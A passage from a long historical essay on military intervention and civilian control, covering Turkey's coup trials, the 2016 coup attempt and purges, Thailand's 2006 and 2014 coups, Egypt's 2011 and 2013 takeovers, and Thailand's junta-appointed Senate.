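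The main Sledgehammer evidence was a set of computer discs, supposedly last written in 2003. Doğan's daughter Pınar and her husband, the economist Dani Rodrik, showed that the files mentioned companies and hospitals by names they acquired only years later. Some documents also contained traces of Microsoft Office 2007, including a typeface that Microsoft had not released to the public by 2003. The trial judges dismissed these objections, and in October 2013 the appeal court upheld 237 convictions.

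The courts began to undo the convictions after the AKP and the Gülen movement fell out. In December 2013 prosecutors whom the government linked to Gülen opened a corruption investigation into ministers' families, and an adviser to Erdoğan soon wrote of a plot against the army. In June 2014 the Constitutional Court ruled that the Sledgehammer defendants had not had a fair trial. In March 2015 a new court acquitted all 236 defendants who were retried, after experts confirmed the forgery. The appeal court overturned the Ergenekon verdicts in 2016, and in 2019 judges found no proof that the organisation had ever existed.

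The acquittals do not rule out that some officers had plotted. In 2007 the magazine *Nokta* printed extracts from a diary that described coup plans in 2003 and 2004. It attributed the diary to the former navy commander Özden Örnek, who denied writing it. Human Rights Watch reported that police raided the magazine, its owner closed it, and prosecutors charged the editor, Alper Görmüş, with insult and libel. The state thus declined to examine a serious allegation against commanders, and later imprisoned hundreds of officers on worse evidence.

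By the summer of 2011 roughly one in ten serving generals and admirals was in jail. That July the chief of the general staff, Işık Koşaner, and the heads of the army, navy and air force left their posts in protest, whereas their predecessors would have sent a memorandum to the government. Erdoğan promoted replacements within days.

### Article 35 points outwards

Parliament rewrote Article 35 of the Internal Service Law on 13 July 2013. In Hürriyet Daily News's translation, the article no longer mentions the Republic, and the army must protect the homeland "against threats and dangers to come from abroad". The army must also maintain a deterrent, carry out missions abroad that parliament has approved, and help keep international peace. Parliament also removed the Republic from the law's definition of military service, leaving only the duty to learn and practise the art of war.

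This closed the gap that officers had used since 1961. The new text gives the army no duty to protect the regime at home and leaves decisions on missions abroad to parliament. The army still fought Kurdish militants inside Turkey, but under other laws that let civilian officials call for troops.

The AKP had been in power for almost eleven years by then and had avoided changing the article until it felt less secure. It introduced the bill in June, while large crowds were protesting against Erdoğan over plans to build on Gezi Park in Istanbul. Parliament passed it ten days after Egypt's army overthrew Erdoğan's ally Mohamed Morsi. Atilla Sandıklı, an analyst whom Arsu quotes, thought the government also wanted to keep the army out of the protests.

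### The attempt of 15 July 2016

Three years after the army lost its legal basis for intervening, some of its officers attempted a coup. On the evening of 15 July 2016, soldiers blocked the Bosphorus bridge in Istanbul, took the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar, hostage and occupied the state broadcaster. Pilots bombed parliament. The General Staff later counted 8,651 participants, about 1.5 per cent of the armed forces. The figure includes conscripts and cadets, many of whom said their officers had told them it was an exercise.

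The plotters made a newsreader announce that a "Peace at Home Council", named after a slogan of Atatürk's, had taken power. They said they were acting against an "autocracy based on fear" in which corruption was widespread, and promised to restore the constitutional order and secular democracy. Their statement closely resembled those of the generals of 1960 and 1980, although Turkish courts have since found that the plot's leaders were followers of a religious preacher. If the courts are right, the guardian claim had become so familiar that people who did not believe in it could use it to recruit believers.

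The evidence that Gülenists took part is strong. Security forces detained civilians with links to the movement at or near the air base the plotters used as their headquarters, and Akar testified that one of his captors offered to put him in touch with Gülen. Gülen denied any role until his death in 2024. Britain's parliamentary foreign affairs committee concluded in 2017 that individual Gülenists had been involved, but found too little evidence to blame the movement's leaders. Other officers may have joined because they opposed Erdoğan or expected to lose their jobs at the promotions meeting in August.

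The plan went wrong early, when an officer warned the intelligence service that afternoon and the plotters started several hours ahead of schedule, while the streets were still full. They failed to catch Erdoğan, who was on holiday, and left private television and mobile networks running. He called his supporters onto the streets in a live video call to CNN Türk. Senior commanders announced that the chain of command had not authorized the coup, and, unlike in 1971, the opposition parties in parliament supported the government.

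Baykan and colleagues attribute the coup's failure mainly to the crowds. They argue that the plotters thought Erdoğan's voters supported him only for material benefits, and did not expect them to risk their lives. As the deaths mounted, the small group of officers behind the coup lost cohesion. But crowds would have had more difficulty stopping a coup that involved the whole high command, as in 1980. SETA (2019) gives the official toll as 251 killed and more than 2,200 injured, excluding the plotters' dead.

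Rewriting Article 35 did not prevent the coup attempt, but the plotters could no longer tell other officers they were performing a statutory duty. Most officers stayed away, though no one can know how much the law contributed to that. The earlier trials may even have helped the plotters by removing secular officers whose posts Gülenists could then fill.

### Emergency decrees and a new presidency

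The government declared a state of emergency on 20 July 2016 and kept it for two years. Ministers could issue decrees with the force of law, which they used to dismiss about 125,000 public employees, usually by listing names without individual evidence. They also closed newspapers, universities and charities. The judges' board suspended 2,745 judges and prosecutors on the day after the coup, before anyone could have investigated them. A decree of 27 July expelled 149 generals and admirals, more than 40 per cent of the total.

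Courts have slowly reversed parts of this. The Turkish Constitutional Court's *Press Release concerning the Judgments on the Applicants’ Dismissal from Public Office* (2026) summarises judgments that upheld the complaint of one person dismissed over alleged Gülen links and rejected two others. The court has also struck down a rule that stopped reinstated employees from claiming damages, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Top court lifts bar on damages claims by civil servants*. Exiled journalists with ties to the Gülen movement founded the center, so it has an interest in the subject.

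On 16 April 2017, with the state of emergency still in force, 51.4 per cent of voters approved constitutional changes that made the presidency far stronger. The changes abolished the office of prime minister and let the president appoint ministers, issue decrees, lead a political party and choose some members of the judges' board. International observers criticised the campaign as unequal, and after counting had begun, the election board decided to accept ballots without the official stamp. Baykan and colleagues argue that the coup gave Erdoğan the pretext for these changes and seemed to confirm his claim that elites were conspiring against the voters.

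### Coup-proofing

Governments that fear their own soldiers use coup-proofing, or measures that make coups harder. They usually divide armed power among several organisations that cannot easily act together. Arab Reform Initiative finds that Turkey followed this pattern after 2016. The government moved the gendarmerie and coast guard to civilian ministries, put the force commanders under the president's authority and strengthened the intelligence services. It also closed the military high schools and set up new recruitment and training systems that stress ideological loyalty. In 2018 Erdoğan placed the chief of the general staff under the defence ministry, ending the arrangement that the drafters of the 1961 constitution had introduced.

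Some of these steps are ordinary in democracies, where defence ministers normally outrank generals, but selecting officers for their beliefs is not. The Arab Reform Initiative warns that it could politicise the security forces. An army loyal to the president may keep him in power after he loses an election, as well as protect him from a coup. Coup-proofing that protects the current president is not the same as civilian control, which should serve whoever wins office next.

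The expulsion of five young officers shows how little independent expression the new system allows. On 30 August 2024, after the official graduation ceremony at the Military Academy, new lieutenants raised their swords and chanted "We are Mustafa Kemal's soldiers". They also recited an oath to defend secular democracy that, according to Turkish Minute, the army had discontinued in 2022. In January 2025 the disciplinary board expelled five of the lieutenants and three of their superiors. One of the five, Ebru Eroğlu, had graduated top of her class.

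The defence ministry insisted that it was punishing a planned act of collective disobedience and not the words. Such disobedience is a reasonable concern in a country where cadets had marched for Colonel Aydemir. The lieutenants' lawyers replied that the ceremony was over and nobody had given an order that they could have disobeyed, according to Duvar English's *Turkish military dismisses lieutenants, targeted by Erdoğan, for Atatürk chanting*. Before the board decided, Erdoğan had publicly promised to remove those responsible, which makes it harder to believe that only discipline was at stake.

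The superiors did better in court than the lieutenants. A judge annulled the dismissal of Colonel Mustafa Alper Topsakal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Court overturns dismissal of colonel over sword oath row*. In June 2026 another court ruled that the battalion commander was negligent at most and that expelling him was disproportionate, according to Samanyolu Haber's *'Kılıçlı yemin' davasında komutanlar için tarihi karar* (2026). Four of the five lieutenants lost their cases. The fifth, Deniz Demirtaş, won and returned to duty, but a higher court reversed the decision after the ministry appealed, according to Samanyolu Haber's *Mahkemeden ‘kılıçlı yemin’ kararları* (2026). On 12 November 2026 the Constitutional Court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over the five lieutenants' complaint of an unfair trial, according to Haberler's *AYM, kılıçlı yemin nedeniyle ihraç edilen 5 teğmenin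 başvurusunu yetkisiz buldu* (2026).

Accusing the army's commanders is still dangerous, even though the army has lost its power over governments. The five lieutenants now face up to four years in prison. Their lawyers had alleged that the board first voted 7–2 against expulsion, then 5–4 in favour under pressure from the commander of the land forces, Selçuk Bayraktaroğlu, who has since become chief of the general staff. Prosecutors found no evidence of this and charged the lieutenants with false accusation, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish officers expelled after secularist oath face up to 4 years* (2026), which relies on the secularist newspaper Sözcü. The charge comes under Article 267 of the penal code, one of the two articles prosecutors used against the editor of *Nokta* in 2007.

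### Overdue reform or a new unchecked power?

The case that civilian control was overdue rests mainly on how the generals used their power. They forced out an elected government in 1997 over dress codes and religious schools, and tried to choose the president in 2007. Both times they claimed to speak for the nation, but voters later gave more support to the politicians the generals had opposed. No intervention has succeeded since 1997, and most of the army obeyed the government during the 2016 coup attempt. Erdoğan's party can still lose elections, as it did to the opposition Republican People's Party in the 2024 local elections.

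Critics who think one unchecked power replaced another can point to the government's methods. The government and its allies broke the high command with forged evidence, enlarged the top courts in the same package that ended the amnesty, and used a failed coup to purge people far outside the army. Gürbüz argues that Europeans forgot the army helped protect secularism when they asked for its political role to shrink, and that Erdoğan's authoritarian rule took the army's place. In 2007, secularists had warned that one party controlling parliament, the cabinet and the presidency could take over the courts.

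Recent events support that prediction. In March 2025 police arrested Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and Erdoğan's strongest rival. On 21 May 2026 an appeal court in Ankara removed Özgür Özel and the rest of the leadership of the Republican People's Party, and restored Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, who had lost the 2023 presidential election to Erdoğan. Human Rights Watch's *Turkiye court removes leadership of main opposition party* (2026) calls the decision deeply damaging to democracy and the rule of law. *Turkish court ousts opposition leader in boost to Erdogan* (Ford, 2026) reports that Özel vowed not to give in.

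Still, the old army was not a good check on power. It guarded secularism much more carefully than fair competition, and its junta had set the 10 per cent threshold that kept smaller parties out of parliament. Its last two attempts to stop Erdoğan's party, the memorandum and the coup, both ended with a stronger president. The reforms of 2001 to 2004 took power from the generals without giving much of it to any one person. After that, most of the power the army lost went to Erdoğan, though it could have gone to parliament and to judges he did not help choose.

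## 2006 to 2014: armies remove elected governments in Thailand and Egypt

While Turkey's army was losing its guardian role, Thailand's army (in 2006 and 2014) and Egypt's (in 2013) removed elected governments after large crowds asked them to. Many of the protesters had good reasons to distrust the leaders they opposed, and they expected the army to remove those leaders and then give power back.

### The Thai coup that seemed to be the last

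On 23 February 1991 Thai officers arrested Prime Minister Chatichai Choonhavan on a plane about to take him to see the king. Chatichai led an elected coalition notorious for corruption, and he had tried to gain influence over the high command. His father, Phin Choonhavan, had led the coup of 1947. The junta appointed a respected former diplomat, Anand Panyarachun, as prime minister and held an election in March 1992.

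General Suchinda Kraprayoon, the junta's most powerful member, had promised not to become prime minister, but he took the post that April. Protesters led by the city's former governor, Chamlong Srimuang, filled central Bangkok, and in May soldiers fired on them. Kongkirati gives the official toll as 44 dead. King Bhumibol summoned Suchinda and Chamlong and rebuked both on television. Suchinda resigned a few days later, after decreeing an amnesty for everyone involved.

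The killings ruined the army's reputation. *The Military and Democratic Backsliding in Thailand* (Panduprasert 2019) reports that many observers concluded the army had left politics for good. In 1997, reformers wrote a new constitution that strengthened prime ministers and set up a Constitutional Court and independent agencies to restrain them, but the reformers left the army alone. A politician allied with Thaksin Shinawatra, the next strong prime minister, told Panduprasert that they had not tried to settle how soldiers and civilian governments should deal with each other.

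### Thaksin and the Yellow Shirts

Thaksin, a telecommunications billionaire, won 248 of the 500 seats in the lower house in 2001 and 377 in 2005. He offered cheap health care, debt relief and village loans, and poor voters in the north and northeast became loyal to him. He also had little patience with limits on his power. About 2,800 people died in extrajudicial killings during his "war on drugs", and Kongkirati reports that more than half of the victims had no connection to drug dealing. Thaksin gained influence over the Senate, which helped choose the members of independent agencies. After 2005 the opposition had too few seats to force a confidence debate on even one minister.

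Thaksin tried to control the army through promotions. He made his cousin army chief in 2003 and moved old classmates from a military preparatory school into important commands. In a leaked American cable that Panduprasert quotes, Thaksin said he wanted these men in place only to block a coup. Elected leaders normally have a say over who commands the army, but Thaksin chose friends and relatives. He also challenged Prem Tinsulanonda, a former army chief and prime minister who headed the king's Privy Council and had long influenced senior appointments.

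In January 2006 Thaksin's family sold its telecommunications company to a Singaporean state fund for $1.88 billion and legally paid no tax on the sale. His opponents formed the People's Alliance for Democracy, whose supporters wore yellow, the king's colour. They asked the king to appoint a new prime minister. Thaksin called an election for April, and the main opposition parties boycotted it.

On 25 April the king told senior judges that it would be undemocratic for him to appoint a prime minister, and asked them to find a solution. The Constitutional Court annulled the election, and the government scheduled another for October. The new election offered a lawful way out of the crisis, although Thaksin would probably have won again.

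In July Prem told army cadets that soldiers belonged to the king and that a government was only "like a jockey". A few days later the army chief, General Sonthi Boonyaratglin, transferred 129 mid-level officers, which weakened Thaksin's friends in the army.

### 19 September 2006

Sonthi seized power on the night of 19 September, while Thaksin was in New York. In the junta's first statements, which BBC News' *Text* (2006) reproduces, the generals blamed the government for unprecedented social division, corruption, interference with independent agencies and affronts to the king. They said they did not intend to rule. The Bangkok Post's *Coup topples Thaksin* reports that plenty of people in the capital welcomed the troops, many of whom had tied yellow ribbons to their guns.

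Sonthi's most urgent argument was that he had prevented bloodshed. The Yellow Shirts had planned a large rally for 20 September, and rumours had spread that the government would attack it. Nobody can prove that Sonthi was wrong, but Panduprasert gives reasons for doubt. The junta had approached its future finance minister before the coup. On 20 September Sonthi told foreign diplomats that Thaksin "had not done anything legally incorrect". When the American ambassador asked why he had acted on the 19th, Sonthi replied, "Thaksin was at his weakest and we were at our strongest." He was explaining the timing by Thaksin's weakness rather than by an emergency. Kongkirati thinks the generals wanted to stop the October election.

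Sonthi promised an election for October 2007, according to JURIST's *Thai army chief promises new constitution in two weeks* (2006). It took place that December, fifteen months after the coup and only two months later than promised. He also made Surayud Chulanont, a retired general from the Privy Council, prime minister. But The Daily Star's *Thai junta to retain grip on power* (2006) reported that, within a week of the coup, Sonthi had said the junta would stay to check the new government. The interim charter let the junta dismiss that government.

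### The constitution of 2007

The junta had abolished the Constitutional Court and replaced it with a tribunal of its own. In May 2007 this tribunal dissolved Thaksin's party for breaking electoral law and banned 111 of its executives from politics for five years. In August about 58 per cent of voters approved a new constitution. Charoensin-o-larn (2007) argued at the time that it limited politicians by giving immense power to the courts and the bureaucracy. The new constitution also made nearly half of the senators appointed, whereas voters had elected all of them under the 1997 constitution.

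By then the junta was losing support. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2008* (2008) attributes this to the junta's slow return to democracy, a fall in the stock market and slow progress in holding Thaksin to account. His supporters formed a new party and won the December election.

In September 2008 the Constitutional Court disqualified the election's winner, Prime Minister Samak Sundaravej, because he had hosted a television cooking show while in office. In December it dissolved his party, while Yellow Shirts were occupying Bangkok's main airport. Military leaders then pushed some of Thaksin's allies in parliament to change sides, which made Abhisit Vejjajiva of the Democrat Party prime minister.

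Thaksin's supporters, the Red Shirts, occupied parts of Bangkok in 2010 and demanded an election. The army cleared the streets by force. Officials counted 89 dead, and an independent group of academics and activists counted 94. Some protesters had weapons, but Panduprasert writes that most of the dead were unarmed. In the July 2011 election, the party of Thaksin's sister Yingluck Shinawatra won 265 of the 500 seats.

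### Deadlock and a second coup, 2013 to 2014

In November 2013 Yingluck's majority in the lower house passed an amnesty bill for political offences going back to 2004. It would have cleared Thaksin, who was living abroad to avoid prison. Many Red Shirts were among its opponents because it would also have cleared Abhisit and his former deputy, Suthep Thaugsuban, over the deaths of 2010. The government abandoned the bill, but Suthep, who was already leading huge protests against it, now set out to bring the government down.

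Suthep's movement, the People's Democratic Reform Committee, demanded "reform before elections". Under its plan, an unelected council of 400 would govern during the reforms, and the movement would choose 100 of the members. Some of the movement's supporters rejected equal votes altogether. The television host Chirmsak Pinthong complained that Thais expected more knowledge from dog show judges than from voters.

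Yingluck called an election for 2 February 2014. The Democrats boycotted it, and protesters blocked polling stations, affecting about six million registered voters. In March the Constitutional Court annulled the election because voting had not taken place everywhere on the same day. On 7 May the court removed Yingluck for improperly transferring a senior official. Thailand now had a caretaker government, no lower house and no agreed date for a new election. The protesters had deliberately created much of this deadlock, and the courts and a reluctant Election Commission had made it worse.

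General Prayuth Chan-ocha, the army chief, insisted as late as 10 May that a coup would solve nothing. On 15 May attackers fired on protesters and threw a grenade at them. At 3 a.m. on 20 May the army declared martial law under a 1914 act and denied that this was a coup. Panduprasert argues that the constitution did not let the army chief declare martial law alone. Prayuth then called the government, the Democrats and both protest movements to talks. When they had not agreed by the second day, he announced that he was taking power.

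Prayuth may have wanted the talks to succeed, but two days was very little time to settle a conflict of almost nine years. Suthep later told supporters that he and Prayuth had been discussing how to remove Thaksin's influence since 2010, which the junta denied. An officer close to the junta told Panduprasert that he began to favour a coup in late 2013 because of corruption in the government's rice-buying scheme. Kongkirati emphasises that the king was 86 and the generals wanted to be in control when he died, a reason they did not give in public.

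The generals who took power in 2014 also wanted to avoid the outcome of the 2006 coup. Thaksin's critics often complained that the earlier junta had wasted that coup, because his party came back within fifteen months. Prayuth therefore made himself prime minister. Officers took twelve cabinet posts and 58 per cent of the seats in the appointed legislature, compared with two posts and 26 per cent of the seats under Surayud.

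### Article 44 and the amnesty clauses

The interim charter of July 2014 gave Prayuth more power than any Thai leader had held for decades. Article 44, translated in full in the International Commission of Jurists' *Excerpts from 2014 Interim Thai Constitution* (2014), let him, as head of the junta, issue any order he considered necessary for reform "in any field", for unity, or against a threat to public order, security, the monarchy, the economy or the running of the state. His orders could have the force of a law, a government decision or a court judgment, and were automatically "legal, constitutional and conclusive".

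Prayuth's only duty under Article 44 was to report each order to the legislature and the prime minister. But he had chosen the legislature's members, and from August 2014 he was also the prime minister. Article 44 gave far broader grounds for intervention than Turkey's Article 35, because it covered almost every kind of public business and let one man decide when to act. It resembled the article under which Sarit had ordered executions, and other juntas between Sarit's and Prayuth's had used similar clauses.

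Prayuth issued about two hundred orders under Article 44. One, in April 2015, replaced martial law in most of the country. It let soldiers hold people for seven days without charge and banned political gatherings of five or more. Others dealt with illegal fishing, aviation safety and the price of lottery tickets. Lottery prices had nothing to do with the danger Prayuth had cited when he took power, though his supporters could reasonably say he was fixing problems elected governments had neglected.

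Article 48 granted amnesty to everyone who had taken part in the seizure of power, including accessories and people who had hired others. It exempted them from "all accountabilities" if their acts were illegal, whether they acted before or after 22 May. Article 47 declared all the junta's orders lawful.

The generals of 2006 had protected themselves similarly. JURIST's *Thailand king approves interim constitution, absolves coup leaders* (2006) reports that Article 37 of that year's interim charter gave them an explicit amnesty. The last section of the 2007 constitution kept that amnesty in force, and the 2017 constitution preserved the 2014 junta's amnesty.

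A group of activists accused Prayuth of insurrection, but the Supreme Court dismissed their case in 2018 because Article 48 of his own charter gave him amnesty. Unlike Pakistan's generals, he did not need the judges to find that his coup had been necessary.

### What the king's approval did

Thai juntas sought the king's approval partly because it could decide whether a coup succeeded. In April 1981, officers known as the Young Turks seized Bangkok, but the royal family stayed with Prime Minister Prem and the coup collapsed. Panduprasert explains that the king's support for one side could settle a coup without fighting, because the losers could surrender early and expect to be allowed into exile.

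Sonthi and his colleagues met the king and queen on the night of the 2006 coup, and the public soon saw a photograph of the meeting. Thaksin reportedly dropped a plan to fight back when he heard about the meeting. Three days later state television announced that the king had appointed Sonthi to head the junta. JURIST's *Thailand king endorses coup leaders in public announcement* (2006) quotes the broadcast as telling civil servants to "listen to orders from General Sonthi". Four days after his 2014 coup, Prayuth also received a royal command appointing him.

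The approval also had a legal purpose. The royalist lawyer Borwornsak Uwanno argued that the king and the people share sovereignty under a constitution. When a coup abolishes that constitution, he argued, sovereignty returns to the king, whose signature on a new charter makes the new order lawful. On this theory the king could refuse to sign, which would make him a real check on the army.

In practice the generals sought the king's approval only after they had taken power, and they supplied the facts, with nobody presenting the other side's case. The preamble to the *Constitution of the Kingdom of Thailand (Interim Edition)* (2014) records what the junta "informed the King" about the crisis, including that Thais had "unfriendly attitudes toward each other". The king may have approved of the coups, or he may have thought that refusing would lead to bloodshed. Thai law made it a crime to insult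 him, so Thais could not safely debate his reasons.

### Egypt's generals take over from Mubarak

In 2011, Egypt's generals took power from President Hosni Mubarak, himself a former air force commander. Mass protests against him began on 25 January. The army promised not to fire on the crowds, and on 11 February Mubarak resigned and handed power to the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces, about twenty senior officers led by Field Marshal Mohamed Hussein Tantawi. Under the constitution, the presidency should have gone to the speaker of parliament. Pakistan's Ayub Khan had ignored a similar rule when he handed power to Yahya Khan in 1969.

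Protesters chanted that the army and the people were "one hand". The generals had their own reason to abandon Mubarak. They suspected that he wanted his son Gamal, a civilian, to succeed him, and Wangge thinks this moved them to act.

On 13 February the council suspended the constitution, dissolved parliament and promised to govern for six months or until elections were over. It governed for more than sixteen months. Military courts tried thousands of civilians, and soldiers and police killed dozens of protesters in the autumn of 2011. But the council also held Egypt's freest parliamentary elections in decades, and the Muslim Brotherhood's party won almost half the seats in the lower house.

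In June 2012 the generals took back much of the power voters had just gained. On 14 June the Supreme Constitutional Court found the election law for the lower house invalid, and the council dissolved the chamber. Egyptians voted in the final round of the presidential election on 16 and 17 June, and as the polls closed, the council issued a declaration limiting the next president's powers.

Under the declaration, the council kept the power to make laws until Egypt had a new parliament. It would decide everything concerning the armed forces, including appointments, and the president needed its consent to declare war. It could also object to clauses of the new constitution, and appoint a new drafting assembly if the existing one ran into difficulties. The generals had just dissolved the parliament themselves, and they gave the missing powers to the council, which nobody had elected. They could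 argue that a president with no parliament and no constitution would otherwise have had no limits.

### Morsi's decree

Mohamed Morsi, the Brotherhood's candidate, won with 51.7 per cent of the vote. In August 2012, after militants killed sixteen soldiers in Sinai, he retired Tantawi, cancelled the June declaration and took over the council's power to make laws. He appointed General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, the head of military intelligence, as his new defence minister. Senior officers had probably agreed to these changes, since several gained from Tantawi's departure, even though the changes looked like a victory for civilian control.

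On 22 November Morsi issued a decree of his own. It barred the courts from reviewing anything he had decided since taking office and from dissolving the assembly that was writing the constitution. It also let him take any measures he thought necessary against a threat to the revolution, the nation or the work of the state. He had some reason to fear the judges, many of whom had served under Mubarak. They had already dissolved one elected chamber and were about to rule on the drafting assembly. But most liberals and Christians had left that assembly because Islamists dominated it, so Morsi was protecting a constitution written mainly by his own side.

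Morsi's decree was close to Article 44 in wording. Both let one man decide what counted as a threat and respond to it without review by the courts. Large protests made Morsi withdraw most of the decree after sixteen days, although its effects stood. Prayuth kept Article 44 for almost five years.

In December about 64 per cent of voters approved the new constitution, on a turnout of only a third. Wangge writes that the army turned against Morsi because it thought the Brotherhood was trying to take control of the military. Officers may have believed this, but the constitution reserved the post of defence minister for an officer and kept the military budget out of ordinary parliamentary debate.

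### The 48-hour ultimatum

In the spring of 2013 young activists began a petition called Tamarod, or "Rebel", which demanded an early presidential election. They claimed 22 million signatures, more than the 13 million votes Morsi had received, but no independent body verified the count. On 30 June, the first anniversary of Morsi's inauguration, huge crowds demonstrated across Egypt. Fuel shortages, power cuts and a falling currency had added to public anger.

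On 1 July the army gave the politicians 48 hours to meet the people's demands, and said it would otherwise impose its own plan. Morsi refused to resign and insisted that he had been legitimately elected. On the evening of 3 July, after soldiers had detained Morsi, Sisi suspended the constitution and announced that the head of the Supreme Constitutional Court, Adly Mansour, would replace Morsi as president. Sisi appeared with the country's leading Muslim cleric, the Coptic pope, the liberal politician Mohamed ElBaradei, an official of the Islamist Nour party and a founder of Tamarod.

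The protesters had asked for an early election. The army instead installed a judge as president and set out a plan to amend the constitution, hold parliamentary elections and only then hold a presidential election.

### Rabaa, 14 August 2013

Morsi's supporters set up two large protest camps in Cairo. On 8 July soldiers fired on a separate sit-in outside the Republican Guard headquarters and killed 61 people, according to official forensic figures in Human Rights Watch's *All According to Plan* (2014). Later that month Sisi asked Egyptians to demonstrate and give him a "mandate" to fight terrorism. Huge crowds did so on 26 July, and hours later police and armed men in plain clothes killed 95 Morsi supporters.

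On 14 August security forces cleared the larger camp, in Rabaa al-Adawiya Square, over about twelve hours. Police led the advance, while soldiers secured the entrances, drove some of the bulldozers and let snipers use a nearby base. Human Rights Watch found that many people had no safe way out for most of the day.

The Forensic Medical Authority counted 627 deaths at Rabaa, and the semi-official National Council for Human Rights counted 624 civilian deaths. These counts probably missed bodies that volunteers had taken to other morgues and hospitals. Human Rights Watch documented 817 deaths, found evidence of up to 246 more and considered a total above 1,000 likely. The prime minister, Hazem al-Beblawy, said that "close to 1,000" people had died at Rabaa and the smaller camp together.

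Officials said the camps disrupted residents' lives, encouraged sectarian hatred and sheltered armed men who had abused captives. Some of this was true. Residents described serious disruption to Human Rights Watch, a few protesters fired on police, and eight officers died. But the interior minister announced that police had found 15 guns in a camp of many thousands of people. Nine days before the operation, his ministry had told human rights groups that it expected as many as 3,500 deaths. *Egypt's Rabaa massacre*, a press account published a year later, notes that many Egyptians thought the killings were justified.

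The government declared the Brotherhood a terrorist organisation in December 2013. The next month Mansour moved the presidential election ahead of the parliamentary one. Sisi, who had said he did not want to govern, resigned from the army in March 2014 and won in May with about 97 per cent of the vote. Officials extended voting to a third day because turnout was low. Egypt did not elect a parliament until late 2015, so Sisi made laws by decree for a year and a half, which Morsi had been accused of wanting to do.

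### The promises and the results

| Takeover | Stated danger | Main civilian allies | Promised timetable | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand, 2006 | Division, corruption and affronts to the king | Yellow Shirts and royalists | Election in October 2007 | Election in December 2007 |
| Egypt, 2011 | Unrest while Mubarak refused to leave | Protesters of nearly every party, including the Brotherhood | Six months, or until elections were over | Over sixteen months of military rule |
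| Egypt, 2013 | Civil conflict | Tamarod, liberals, religious leaders and the Nour party | A parliament first, then a president | Sisi president in June 2014; parliament elected in late 2015 |
| Thailand, 2014 | Political conflict spreading across the country | Suthep's movement and many Democrats | Election in October 2015 | Election in March 2019 |

These figures understate how long the armies kept their influence. Thailand's junta of 2006 left on time, but generals helped choose the prime minister in 2008. Egypt had a civilian president from July 2013 to June 2014, while Sisi remained defence minister and held most of the power.

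Foreign governments did little to shorten military rule. The United States suspended $4.7 million in security aid to Thailand in 2014 but continued its annual joint exercises there. It withheld weapons from Egypt until March 2015. Wangge points out that both armies could turn to China and Russia, and that Egypt's army could also turn to Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states.

### Was the army the only way out?

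Supporters of the 2006 coup had a serious argument that Thaksin had captured the bodies meant to check him, so his election wins were no longer a sufficient answer to complaints about his rule. The Constitutional Court had acquitted him by a single vote in 2001, and the opposition could not question him properly in parliament. But about four months before the coup, the same court had annulled an election he had won. After the coup, the generals abolished the court and wrote themselves an amnesty, which left Thailand with fewer checks than before. They had promised to end the country's divisions, but within four years Bangkok had its worst political violence in decades.

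The argument for the 2014 coup was stronger in one respect, because about 28 people had died in six months of protests, no government could function, and the deaths mostly stopped once the army took over. But troops could have protected polling stations, which would have dealt with the immediate cause of the deadlock and left the choice of government to voters. The army also governed for almost five years, which was not necessary to restore order.

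Egypt's coup is the hardest case to judge. Morsi had once put himself above the courts, Egypt had no lower house to impeach him, and the next presidential election was three years away. The American secretary of state, John Kerry, said the army was "restoring democracy". Many Egyptians feared a civil war like Syria's, and nobody can know what would have happened if Morsi had stayed.

Still, the army could have pressed for the early vote that the petition demanded, with Morsi or another Brotherhood candidate free to stand. Parliamentary elections were overdue because a court had postponed them in March, and a hostile parliament could have restrained Morsi. Instead the army removed him, and security forces killed more than 1,150 demonstrators in July and August 2013, by Human Rights Watch's count. If the army's aim was to prevent political killings, it failed within weeks.

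Supporters of all three coups pointed to the crowds as proof that the people had asked for help. Scholars still dispute whether this can ever make a coup democratic. In practice, nobody can measure such a request fairly, and the army decided which crowds spoke for the nation. Thailand's army acted for the Yellow Shirts in 2006 and against the Red Shirts in 2010, although both could bring hundreds of thousands of people onto the streets. In July 2013 Sisi himself called for crowds in Egypt. People who had asked the army to act also had no agreed way to tell it to stop.

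### The civilians who had invited the army

Thailand's junta mostly rewarded its allies but gave them little power. Prayuth appointed Yellow Shirt leaders, academics, journalists and activists to a 250-member National Reform Council. Kongkirati finds that some of them distrusted the generals but hoped to advance their own causes, and that their presence helped keep the junta in power. The army held many critics of the coup in camps for what it called "attitude adjustment".

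Allies of the army could not count on its protection for long. In 2016 Prayuth used Article 44 to remove Bangkok's elected governor, Sukhumbhand Paribatra, who had belonged to the Democrat Party and was rumoured to have links to Suthep. In 2018 police arrested Buddha Issara, a monk who had run one of the main protest sites in 2014. The Democrats lost all their seats in Bangkok in 2019. In 2021 a court sentenced Suthep to five years in prison over the protests, but he got bail while he appealed. The same court also convicted three ministers in Prayuth's government, who lost their posts as a result.

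Egypt's generals turned on their allies much faster. The Brotherhood had cooperated with them in 2011 and was illegal by the end of 2013. ElBaradei became vice-president after Morsi's removal, resigned on the day of the Rabaa killings and left the country. A law professor then took him to court, accusing him of betraying the nation's trust. Tamarod split over whether to support Sisi for president.

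The April 6 movement, a youth group that had helped bring down Mubarak, had collected signatures for Tamarod. In November 2013 the new government enacted a law restricting demonstrations, and the group protested against it. That December a court sentenced the group's founder, Ahmed Maher, to three years in prison, and in April 2014 another court banned the movement.

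## 2017 to 2026: Thailand, Egypt and Pakistan fix military power in law

The armies of Thailand, Egypt and Pakistan have not overthrown a government since 2014. Instead, constitutions and ordinary laws have given them the kind of power that officers used to take by force and hold for a few years. Civilians voted for most of these laws, some willingly and some with little choice.

### Thailand's appointed Senate

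Prayuth's junta took almost three years to produce a permanent constitution. Meechai Ruchuphan, a lawyer who had also worked on charters for earlier juntas, led the drafting committee. In August 2016 about 61 per cent of voters approved the text. A second question asked whether a joint sitting of parliament should choose the prime minister for the first five years, so that reforms could continue. 58 per cent agreed. The wording of the question left out that the junta would pick the upper house.

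The junta's referendum law set prison terms of up to ten years for false, rude or inflammatory statements about the draft, and police arrested people who campaigned for a no vote. Rejecting the draft would have left the junta in power to write another one. As in Turkey in 1982, some people probably voted yes because they wanted an election.

The constitution took effect in April 2017. Its temporary sections created a 250-member Senate with five-year terms. Six seats went automatically to the heads of the armed forces, army, navy, air force and police and to the defence ministry's top official. The junta chose the other 244, taking 194 from a list its selection committee had drawn up and 50 from a shortlist of people who had competed within occupational groups. About a hundred senators were soldiers or police officers, and one was Prayuth's brother.

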